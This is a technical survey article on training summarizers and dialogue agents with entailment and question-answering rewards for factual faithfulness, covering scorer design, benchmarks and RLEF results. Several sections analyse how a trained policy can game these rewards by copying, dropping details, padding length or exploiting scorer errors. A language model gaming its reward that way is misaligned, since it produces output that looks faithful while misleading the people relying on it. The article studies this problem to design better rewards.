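# Entailment and question-answering rewards for factual faithfulness

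## Hallucination, entailment and training by reward

Entailment rewards and question-answering rewards are training signals for language models that write from a given text, such as a summarizer condensing a news article or a dialogue agent playing a described character. During training, the model writes an output, an automatic checker (the *scorer*) rates how well the output agrees with the source, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer is usually either an entailment classifier, which estimates whether the output follows from the source, or a question-answering system, which answers the same questions from two texts and compares the answers. Researchers built most of the founding systems between 2018 and 2023 to remedy *hallucination*, which is content in an output that the source contradicts or does not support.

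### Faithfulness and truth

An output is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes an article that mentions Kevin O'Malley without giving his job. The paper's summarizer called him the Irish Ambassador. Roit and colleagues accept that this is correct but still count it as an error, because nothing in the article supports it. Conversely, if an article contains a false statement, a summary that repeats it is still faithful.

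Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) are less strict. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, they accept an unsupported statement if it is true and improves the summary, as when a sports report benefits from its writer's knowledge of the game. Their own data make this exception hard to apply. Four systems of the time summarized 500 BBC articles, and the researchers asked three annotators to mark every unsupported stretch of text. Annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google. Over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The best system wrote a faithful summary for 26.9% of the articles, and another 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true. These models were small by present standards, and the rates do not carry over to current ones. Strictness is also practical, because a scorer given only the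 source and the summary has no evidence of whether an addition is true and can at best measure whether the source supports it.

Maynez and colleagues also sort hallucinations by origin. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the source. In summarizing an article on the London mayoral race, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but the article describes Khan only as a likely rival for the post. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material with no basis in the source, such as the first name "Nigel" for the candidate Zac Goldsmith. Extrinsic hallucinations were much more common. Depending on the system, they appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries, while intrinsic ones appeared in 17% to 20%.

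### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the *premise*, entails another, the *hypothesis*, contradicts it or does neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected examples by showing crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asking for one new caption that is definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. Their instructions used the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

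| Label | Hypothesis | Relation to the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Follows from it |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | May or may not be true, given the premise |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Cannot be true of the same scene |

The standard for entailment is what a reasonable reader would infer, which is looser than logical proof and leaves room for disagreement. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label a tenth of their 570,152 sentence pairs, all five labels matched in 58% of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the labels scored 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

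Entailment has a direction. The two dogs in the field entail animals outdoors, but animals outdoors do not entail two dogs in a field. For summaries the source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, since a summary always contains less than its source. (Maynez and colleagues at one point word the relation the other way round, though their argument needs it in this direction.)

With these roles, saying that the source entails the summary is close to saying that the summary is faithful, since a reader who accepts the article should accept everything in the summary. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the idea behind all entailment-based checks. It equates intrinsic errors with contradiction and extrinsic errors with neutral, but these categories match only roughly. The London article doesn't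 support the claim that Sadiq Khan is a former mayor, but it doesn't contradict it either. Conversely, the survey classes an invented death toll in an earthquake summary as neutral, although the article reports no immediate injuries, which nearly contradicts it. The distinction hardly matters for training if only entailment is rewarded, because neutral and contradictory content both fail. It does matter that most hallucinated content in summaries seems to be neutral, because human annotators agree least on that label.

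Entailment also leaves out most of what makes a summary good, including relevance and completeness. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system that copied that sentence would get a perfect score from a perfect classifier, whatever the sentence was about. An entailed summary is also nearly always still entailed after the place, the date and the cause are removed.

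Dialogue calls for a different use of the same labels. An agent may have a persona, a few short sentences describing its character, and a good reply often has nothing to do with them. "How are you today?" is an acceptable reply even though it is neutral towards every persona fact. The fault to avoid is contradiction, which *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) defines broadly. It counts "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor" as contradictory because the same person is unlikely to say both, though a person could hold both qualifications.

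### Why likelihood training does not penalise hallucination

The usual way to train a summarizer is to show it sources paired with human-written *reference summaries* and to raise the probability it gives to the human wording. For a source *x* and a reference of *n* words, training minimises the loss

$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

where $y^*_t$ is the *t*-th word of the reference. At each position the model has the source and the human summary so far, and the loss is small if it gives a high probability to the next human word.

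No part of this sum measures whether the source supports a word. The source serves as context for predicting what a human wrote, and a wrong surname adds no more to the loss than any other substitute that takes the same probability away from the right word. When the reference contains unsupported material, learning to produce it lowers the loss. For example, the London article does not give the year of the election, but the reference summary has "2016". A fine-tuned GPT model, one of the systems that Maynez and colleagues tried, also produced "2016", which happened to be correct. The same sentence also described a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" seeking to become Labour's candidate, but no such MP existed.

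A second weakness is *exposure bias*. During training, the model always continues human-written text, but in use it continues its own output. An early mistake then becomes part of the context for everything after it, and the model was never trained to continue from such mistakes.

### Policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs. The model is called the *policy*, and the score of a finished output is the *reward*. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) developed a simple version of the method for captions, and *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) applied it to summaries. One training step works as follows.

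1. The policy writes an output $y^s$ by drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The scorer takes the finished output and returns a number, $r(y^s)$.
3. The policy writes a second output $\hat{y}$ for the same source, this time choosing the most probable word at every position. Its score, $r(\hat{y})$, is the baseline.
4. If the random output beat the baseline, the algorithm raises the probability of the words in it. If it fell short, the algorithm lowers them.

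In symbols, the step reduces the loss

$$L_{rl} = \left(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\right) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose the random summary gets an entailment probability of 0.9 and the baseline summary 0.6. The factor in front is then −0.3, so reducing the loss makes the random summary more probable. If the random summary had scored 0.4, the factor would be +0.2 and reducing the loss would make it less probable. All the words in a summary share one factor, so if a twenty-word summary scores badly because of a single invented name, the other nineteen words also lose probability. Training needs many samples to penalize the name specifically.

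The baseline reduces noise. Entailment probabilities are never negative, so without a baseline every sampled output, good or bad, would gain some probability, and the policy would learn only from how much the gains differed. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the updates. Rennie and colleagues prove this from the fact that the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one whatever the parameters are. The gradient of that sum is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any constant still gives zero.

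Policy gradients suit this problem because derivatives cannot pass from the scorer through the generated text to the policy. Ordinary neural-network training differentiates the score through every intermediate step, back to the parameters. An entailment classifier is itself a neural network and can be differentiated with respect to its numerical inputs, but each word of the text it scores is a discrete choice. A tiny change in the policy's parameters slightly changes the probability of each word, while the chosen word either stays the same or is replaced by another. A question-answering scorer may add more discrete steps by generating questions and answers before it computes a score. The policy-gradient loss needs derivatives only of the policy's own log-probabilities and treats the reward as a plain number, however the scorer computed it.

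The first uses of the method in text generation relied on this freedom. Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr, an automatic score for captions, and raised the best result on a public benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an output shares with the reference, and raised ROUGE-1 (the single-word version) on news summaries from 38.30 to 41.16. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) describes an early system with an entailment reward, built on the same update and again using the most probable output as the baseline.

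Because training uses only the score and ignores how it was produced, a high score for a bad output moves the policy towards that output just as readily as a high score for a good one. Paulus and colleagues warned that training can raise a score without improving readability or relevance, and they mixed the likelihood loss back in to keep the language natural. Later systems, such as that of Roit and colleagues, start from a supervised *anchor model* and add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when the policy gives an output a higher probability than the anchor model does.

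### The datasets

Much of the evidence comes from XSum, a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 and introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* The articles open with a one-sentence introduction by a journalist. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. They wanted a task that copying could not solve, and they found that 36% of the words and 83% of the two-word sequences in the references do not occur in the article. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the corresponding figures are about 17% and 54%.

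Some of that novelty is rewording and some is new information. A journalist need not repeat a fact from the opening sentence, so when that sentence is removed to serve as the summary, the remaining article may not support it. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinated content in 76.9% of the XSum references, leaving 23.1% faithful; Roit and colleagues cite this result as 20%. Roit and colleagues also asked their own raters a yes-or-no question about 100 test articles, whether the article supports everything in the summary. For the reference summaries, 23.6% of the judgements were positive, close to the earlier figure despite the different procedure. A model that learns XSum well by likelihood learns to add unsupported information, and ROUGE gives credit for matching the additions in the references.

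The version of CNN/Daily Mail that Paulus and colleagues used has 287,113 training pairs. Its summaries are bullet-point highlights, which Roit and colleagues describe as mostly copied from the article's sentences. On the Daily Mail part, using an article's first four sentences as the summary gives a ROUGE-1 of 40.68, while using the first sentence of an XSum article gives 16.30. The cleaned version of TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") that Roit and colleagues used has about 120,000 Reddit posts with short summaries.

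*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced PersonaChat, the standard collection for dialogue. One group of crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing an assigned persona, and produced 10,907 dialogues. Zhang and colleagues expected people to paste their persona sentences into the chat, so they wrote code to reject copied messages.

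A policy trained with an entailment or question-answering reward has no such guard unless someone builds one. Its score can rise because it invents less, but also because it copies more, leaves out whatever might be wrong, or finds outputs that the scorer wrongly rates as faithful. Researchers track copying through *coverage*, which measures how many of the summary's words occur in the source, and *density*, which measures how long the copied stretches are. Do these rewards reduce hallucination, or do they mainly teach the policy to copy and to exploit the scorer?

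## How an entailment classifier scores a summary

Whether a policy can profit from copying or leaving things out depends partly on how the scorer arrives at its number. An NLI classifier judges one hypothesis against one premise, usually a sentence each, while a summary may have several sentences and its source several dozen. A typical scorer gets from one to the other in five steps:

1. Take a premise, either the source or a text that stands in for it.
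2. Split the summary, and sometimes the premise, into smaller units.
3. Run the classifier on pairs of units to get entailment probabilities.
4. Combine the probabilities into one score for the summary.
5. Convert that score into the reward.

### The premise

The early system in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* used the reference summary as the premise instead of the more obvious choice, the source article. Its classifier estimated the probability that the reference entails each generated sentence. The researchers reasoned that entailment is transitive, so if the source entails the reference and the reference entails the sentence, the source entails the sentence too. They also tried the full article as the premise and got worse results. They guessed that the classifier could not handle long premises because it had been trained on short ones.

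The transitivity argument holds only if the reference is faithful to the article. This is reasonable to assume for CNN/Daily Mail, the dataset used, but not for XSum, where most references contain hallucinations and a policy would earn reward by repeating them. Even a perfect reference leaves out most of the article. A generated sentence about something the human writer left out gets a low score even if the article supports it, so the score partly measures agreement with the writer's choice of content.

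Later scorers compare the summary with the source article. Roit and colleagues give their classifier the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. The classifier, an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, outputs the character "1" for entailment or "0" for anything else, and the probability of "1" is the entailment score. This reward doesn't require a reference summary, so it also works on articles that nobody has summarized.

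### Whole summaries, sentences and claims

Reading everything at once can hide an error. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a source of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which the source does not support. A competitive classifier that read the two texts whole gave the summary an entailment probability of 0.91. When the researchers ran the classifier on every pair of sentences instead, it produced these probabilities:

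| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The scorer keeps the highest value in each column, because one supporting source sentence is enough, and then averages over the summary sentences. The result here is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows where the problem is. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, had already used the same rule. For a summary *S* with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a source *D*,

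$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where $N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that source sentence *d* entails summary sentence $s_j$.

Laban and colleagues call this version SummaC-ZS. It relies on a single maximum, so one mistakenly high value in a long article is enough to pass a bad sentence. Their second version, SummaC-Conv, counts how many of the probabilities in the whole column fall into each of 50 equal ranges and applies learned weights to the counts. The researchers fitted those weights on 10,000 artificial examples, half of them deliberately corrupted.

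They compared the versions by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faithful summaries that the scorer accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing or accepting every summary gets 50%, however rare the errors are. On six datasets of human-labelled news summaries, SummaC-ZS reached 72.1% and SummaC-Conv 74.4%.

Splitting helps some classifiers more than others. A classifier trained only on MultiNLI, a standard sentence-pair dataset, scored 56.4% on whole texts and 73.5% when it compared single summary sentences with pairs of neighbouring source sentences. A classifier also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built largely from Wikipedia revisions, improved only from 72.1% to 74.7% with the same change. Splitting also lowers the score of a faithful summary sentence that combines facts from two distant source sentences, because neither source sentence entails it alone.

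AlignScore (2023) keeps more context from the source. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, the scorer splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summary into sentences. It keeps the highest chunk score for each sentence and averages those scores. Its classifier was trained on seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase.

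A sentence can contain several claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary sentence in which some airlines say they cannot control the weather or labour problems, and experts dispute this. This sentence contains four *atomic facts*, one for each combination of speaker and factor. In the source, the expert agrees that airlines cannot control the weather and disputes only the claim about labour, so one of the four facts is false and the sentence fails.

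Checking such facts one by one brought no consistent gain in the *MiniCheck* experiments. When a sentence passed only if every fact in it passed, the balanced accuracy of GPT-4 rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while that of the paper's own best model, MiniCheck-FT5, fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. A typical sentence contains two to four facts, so checking them separately took about two to four times as much computation. MiniCheck-FT5 may benefit less because it was trained on data that requires checking every part of a sentence. To make that data, the researchers had GPT-4 write, for each fact, two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing both. A second document without one of the two sentences served as an example of missing support.

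Checking a summary sentence by sentence still matters with much newer models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that asks three separate models questions about each part of a text. On multi-sentence summaries of news articles, the checker was right in 15 cases where one of those models, reading the whole summary at once, was wrong. In eight of the 15, it was right because checking each sentence separately isolated a single wrong detail.

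### Combining the sentence scores

Suppose a summary has two sentences, an invented one that scores 0.10 and a sound one that scores 0.95. Their average is 0.525. Suppose the policy then adds a third sentence, copied from the article, that scores 0.99. The average rises to 0.68 even though the invented sentence is still there, while the minimum score stays at 0.10.

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* uses a third rule, which adjusts the average for length:

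$$\text{Entail} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\right) \times \frac{\text{tokens in the generated summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference summary}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the reference entails sentence *j*. The researchers added the length factor because very short sentences were getting misleadingly high scores. With a 50-token reference, a 10-token summary with an entailment score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.19, while a 50-token summary with a score of 0.60 gets 0.60. But the formula has no upper limit, so a policy can increase its reward by writing summaries longer than the reference. A 100-token summary with a score of 0.60 gets 1.20.

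If all the sentences are equally long, the generated length is *n* times the length of one sentence, and this *n* cancels the *n* that the average divides by. The reward is then proportional to the sum of the probabilities. Adding an invented sentence with a probability of 0.02 would lower the average, but it raises the sum slightly, so this formula doesn't penalize the policy for adding it.

The table applies the three rules to the two-sentence example and to three modified versions of it. We assume that all sentences are the same length and that the reference has two sentences.

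| Summary | Average | Minimum | Length-adjusted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (0.10, 0.95) | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Copied sentence added (0.10, 0.95, 0.99) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Invented sentence deleted (0.95) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Invented sentence corrected (0.90, 0.95) | 0.925 | 0.90 | 0.925 |

A reader would presumably want the correction, but none of the rules ranks it first. The average favours deletion and also rewards copying. The minimum doesn't reward copying, but it still favours deletion, and the safest output is a single sentence because adding another can never raise the minimum. With the length adjustment, deletion no longer raises the score, and copying raises it most.

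*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve scorers, suggests using the minimum score instead of the average, which can hide a small error, but the minimum also rejects faithful texts more often. When Laban and colleagues replaced the final average in SummaC-ZS with a minimum, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. With a minimum, one mistaken low score is enough to reject a good summary. Their test used existing summaries, however, and a rule that classifies those well may still be a poor training target, because a policy changes its summaries in response to the rule. In training, the minimum also gives no reward for improving any sentence other than the worst one.

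Much of this does not apply to XSum, because its summaries are one sentence long and so the average and minimum sentence scores are the same. A policy trained on XSum can still drop details from the sentence or copy more of its words from the source.

### From probability to reward

The last step determines how much the reward increases when a summary improves. A designer can use the entailment probability itself, its logarithm, or a binary reward that is 1 above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

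| Entailment probability | Natural logarithm | Yes/no, threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 1 |

When the entailment probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward rises by 0.40 if it is the probability itself, 0.59 if it is the logarithm, and 1 if it is the classifier's yes-or-no decision. From 0.9 to 0.99, the increases are 0.09, about 0.10 and zero. The probability and its logarithm therefore reward improvement almost equally near 1, but they differ greatly near 0. A rise from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 0.49 to the probability and 3.91 to the logarithm.

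Using the logarithm of the entailment probability as the reward penalizes confident rejections most. If one policy's summaries all score 0.5, and another's score 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, both average 0.5, but the average logarithm is −0.69 for the first and −2.31 for the second. The larger penalty is useful if a score of 0.01 reliably indicates a hallucination, but it is just as large when the classifier confidently rejects a faithful summary.

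Roit and colleagues train on the logarithm of the classifier's entailment probability and use a threshold of 0.5 only to decide whether a finished summary counts as entailed. Their KL penalty is a difference of logarithms, so both parts of the reward are on a logarithmic scale.

The probability often works like a yes/no decision because most fact-checking models return scores near 0 or 1, according to *MiniCheck*. Moving the threshold a little therefore changes few verdicts. The logarithms of 0.01 and 0.0001 still differ (−4.6 and −9.2), but such a difference may only reflect the classifier's overconfidence.

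A yes/no reward can leave training without a signal. In the policy-gradient step described earlier, the update depends on the difference between the sampled summary's reward and the baseline's. If both summaries score below the threshold, the difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that article, even if one summary is clearly better. However, a yes/no reward also gives the policy no incentive to raise an accepted summary's score from 0.9 to 0.99, a range where score differences may have little to do with faithfulness.

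### Agreement with human judgement

The first attempts to use off-the-shelf classifiers on summaries went badly. Falke and colleagues let a summarizer produce several candidate summaries for each CNN/Daily Mail article and used an entailment classifier to pick the best. In a sample of 107 articles, each with five candidates including at least one correct and one incorrect, the summarizer's own first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. A classifier built on the language model BERT reduced this to 28.0%, while the weakest of the five classifiers raised it to 51.4%, about what a random choice would give. An older classifier called ESIM helped slightly in this sample, but on 100 test articles it increased the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. The researchers did not yet have the BERT model for that test.

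One article reported that the home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate sentence incorrectly described the home as "built for inspection", but all five classifiers gave the sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. In a separate test on 373 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, the best classifier ranked the incorrect one higher 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people.

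Since Falke and colleagues used the same max-then-average rule as SummaC-ZS, the later improvement must come largely from better classifiers. When Laban and colleagues ran SummaC-ZS with an older type of network, trained on the photo captions of Bowman and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was 56.9%, against 72.1% with their best classifier. Their results were also uneven, with SummaC-ZS reaching only 58.4% and SummaC-Conv 66.4% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. For both figures, the researchers had used human labels to choose a separate threshold for each dataset.

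*TRUE* avoids thresholds by reporting the *area under the ROC curve*. This is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen faithful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing would give 50 and perfect ranking would give 100. The comparison covers summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and factual claims from 11 datasets. The averages leave out two of these datasets because SummaC-ZS had been trained on related material.

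- An 11-billion-parameter T5 classifier that reads both texts whole scored 81.5.
- SummaC-ZS scored 81.4.
- The best question-answering scorer, Q², scored 80.7.
- An average of these three scored 86.0.
- Simple word overlap scored 63.8.

The T5 classifier's result is due partly to its size, since a smaller version scored 76.8. All three leading scorers did worse on sources longer than about 200 words.

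Roit and colleagues took their reward from this T5 classifier, so these figures measure a scorer that was used in training. It ranks the unfaithful text higher in nearly one pair in five, and in more than one in five on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues, where it scored 77.9. Some of its apparent mistakes are errors by the human annotators. The *TRUE* researchers found wrong labels in 10 of 100 random examples they rechecked, and in 35 of 80 examples that all three leading scorers had missed.

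The current standard benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced with ten datasets of human-labelled claims, most of them written by language models. It measures balanced accuracy with one fixed threshold, which is harder than tuning the threshold on each dataset. A T5 classifier of the same size from the *TRUE* researchers scored only 61.0% on it, and 52.3% on XSum. The benchmark's maintainers have since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*), which the table leaves out of the later averages to keep them comparable. The first four rows come from *MiniCheck*, the fifth from *HalluGuard* (2025) and the last two from Hobbs and Hinson, who copied the row for nimble-v4-max from the public leaderboard in November 2026.

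| Scorer | Average of ten datasets (%) | CNN/Daily Mail summaries (%) | XSum summaries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 52.4 | 71.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 (as tested in 2024) | 75.3 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| nimble-v4-max | 78.4 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| GauntletScore | 78.7 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

Average scores have risen only about three points since 2024, even though language models have improved greatly. Part of the remaining gap may be noise in the labels. Every leading system scores only about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the ten datasets.

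The top two systems on the leaderboard are too close to separate. Hobbs and Hinson report that their system averages 79.5% over all eleven datasets, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, and the score of nimble-v4-max falls inside that interval. They are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, and they ran the test themselves. They have published the system's verdicts, so others can check the score, but they have not published the system. Its lead on CNN/Daily Mail is based on 57 unsupported summaries, of which it caught 33.

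An average like this can hide very different errors. Nimble-v4-max belongs to a class of "decision models" that appeared in 2026. They answer a closed question with a probability instead of text, and a reward needs a probability. Hobbs and Hinson tested two unnamed commercial models of this class on a sample of about 3,000 claims. Both accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. A general-purpose frontier model, also unnamed, accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Its balanced accuracy of 79.6% was statistically indistinguishable from the full GauntletScore system's 80.0% on the same sample. As a reward, either decision model would let about a third of unsupported claims through, while the frontier model would penalize faithful claims more often.

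Large-model judges do less well at grading how wrong a text is. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added increasing amounts of factual error to correct answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. The correlation between the amount of error and the score was −0.63 for a small Gemma 3 model acting as judge and −0.82 for a larger Gemma 3 model combined with NLI, where −1 would be perfect. These two figures are hard to compare directly because the models differ in size, but judges without NLI were generally weaker. The comparison included no frontier models.

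Most of these tests also pool texts from many sources, whereas a reward mainly has to rank different summaries of the same source. The sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues came closest to that task, and even people chose the wrong sentence about one time in six.

Cost also limits the choice of scorer, because training needs a score for every summary that the policy samples. Checking the 13,000 claims of the original benchmark cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5. At those 2024 prices, scoring a million sentences would cost roughly $8,000 with GPT-4 and $18 with MiniCheck-FT5. Speed also varies widely among the older scorers. On one graphics processor, Laban and colleagues scored about 430 documents a minute with SummaC, between 20 and 35 with question-answering scorers, and 6,200 with a classifier that read each document whole.

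## Training summarizers on an entailment reward

### Alternating entailment with other rewards

The early system in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* was a small recurrent network that could copy words straight from the article. The researchers trained it on CNN/Daily Mail with the self-critical update described earlier, using their length-adjusted entailment score as the reward. Like Paulus and colleagues, they kept the likelihood loss in the mixture:

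$$L = \gamma L_{rl} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ml}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the reward counts against imitation of the human summaries.

The researchers also trained on a second reward. Adding two rewards together requires a weight for each, and good weights are hard to find when the scores have different scales, so they alternated, using the entailment reward for one mini-batch (the small group of examples behind a single update) and the second reward for the next. The second reward was either ROUGE or ROUGESal, a variant that gives important words more credit. To estimate importance, they trained a separate network on a reading-comprehension dataset and treated the answers to the dataset's questions as examples of important phrases.

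The table shows the results of training with one reward at a time. METEOR, like ROUGE, compares a summary with the reference, but it also counts synonyms as matches. The last column gives the share of the summary's four-word sequences that do not occur in the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Entailment score (%) | New four-word sequences (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | 39.41 | 18.27 | 27.21 | 8.81 |
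| ROUGE reward | 39.99 | 18.93 | 28.23 | 10.23 |
| Entailment reward | 39.53 | 20.15 | 28.98 | 10.26 |

The entailment score rose by 1.77 points, which is statistically significant but small for a model trained on that score. Training with the ROUGE reward, which does not measure entailment, produced a gain more than half as large. The score uses the reference summary as the premise, so a policy that matches the reference better will tend to score higher, although the researchers report similar trends with the article as the premise. The summaries also contained more new four-word sequences, which is evidence against copying as the explanation, but the increase was the same with the ROUGE reward. Only the METEOR gain is clearly larger with the entailment reward. METEOR gives more weight to covering the reference than to brevity, and the reward's length factor favours long summaries, so length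 may account for part of that gain.

Human raters compared the combined model, trained on both ROUGESal and entailment, with an older summarizer by another group. Over 100 articles, they preferred the combined model 55 times to 34 for relevance, which in their instructions included correctness, and 54 times to 33 for readability. Because the combined model was the only one compared with the older summarizer, these results don't show the effect of the entailment reward alone.

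### Reinforcement learning from entailment feedback

Roit and colleagues returned to the idea in 2023 with a much stronger classifier and rewarded only entailment. They call the method *reinforcement learning with entailment feedback*, or RLEF. The main policy and the classifier each have 11 billion parameters, and the policy starts as a copy of the supervised anchor model.

The classifier expects a complete sentence, so the policy receives the entailment reward only when it produces the token that ends the summary. Every earlier token earns zero. For an article *x* and a summary *y*, the total reward combines the logarithm of the entailment probability with the KL penalty:

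$$r(x, y) = (1 - \alpha) \log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi^{SL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{SL}$ is the anchor model, $\pi^{RL}$ is the policy and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

This formula determines what an ideal policy would do. Up to a constant, the average reward equals $-\alpha$ times the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the policy and the distribution

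$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{SL}(y \mid x) \; P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ has the highest average reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the exponent is 9. Take two summaries that are equally likely under the anchor, with entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The ideal policy generates the first about 200 times as often as the second, because $(0.9/0.5)^9 \approx 198$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the exponent is 4 and the ratio is about 10. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how much the method depends on the anchor. The reward reweights summaries that the anchor could already generate, and one with almost no probability under the anchor stays rare even if it is perfectly faithful. Roit and colleagues expect that the method would work less well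 from a weaker starting model.

RLEF uses an *actor-critic* algorithm, which can credit or blame individual words, whereas the self-critical update gives every word in a summary the same credit or blame. Alongside the policy (the actor), the researchers trained a *value network* (the critic) to predict the final reward from the article and the unfinished summary. If the prediction drops when the policy writes an invented name, the algorithm can lower the probability of that name without equally penalizing the words before it. The critic starts as a copy of the supervised summarizer, modified to output a single number. Because the policy can already summarize and bad predictions could damage it, the researchers trained the critic for 5,000 steps before updating the policy.

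Training takes a lot of computation. One run took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the researchers made 24 such runs to choose the settings.

### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues compared RLEF with two simpler ways of using the same classifier. For the *filtered* model, they ran the classifier on the reference summaries in the training set, kept the 60% of pairs that it accepted, and trained on those by maximum likelihood. For the *control-phrase* model, they kept all the pairs and added a phrase before each article that stated whether its summary was entailed. To summarize new articles, they always gave this model the phrase for an entailed summary.

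Eleven trained raters then judged summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters per summary. They answered yes or no to whether the article supports everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captures a main idea (salience), and whether it contains only the necessary details (conciseness). They were instructed to answer "no" for any slight deviation. They did not rate summaries from the control-phrase model.

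| Summaries | Entailed according to the classifier (%) | Q² score | ROUGE-1 | Attribution (%) | Salience (%) | Conciseness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Control phrase | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | – | – | – |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
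| Human references | – | – | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

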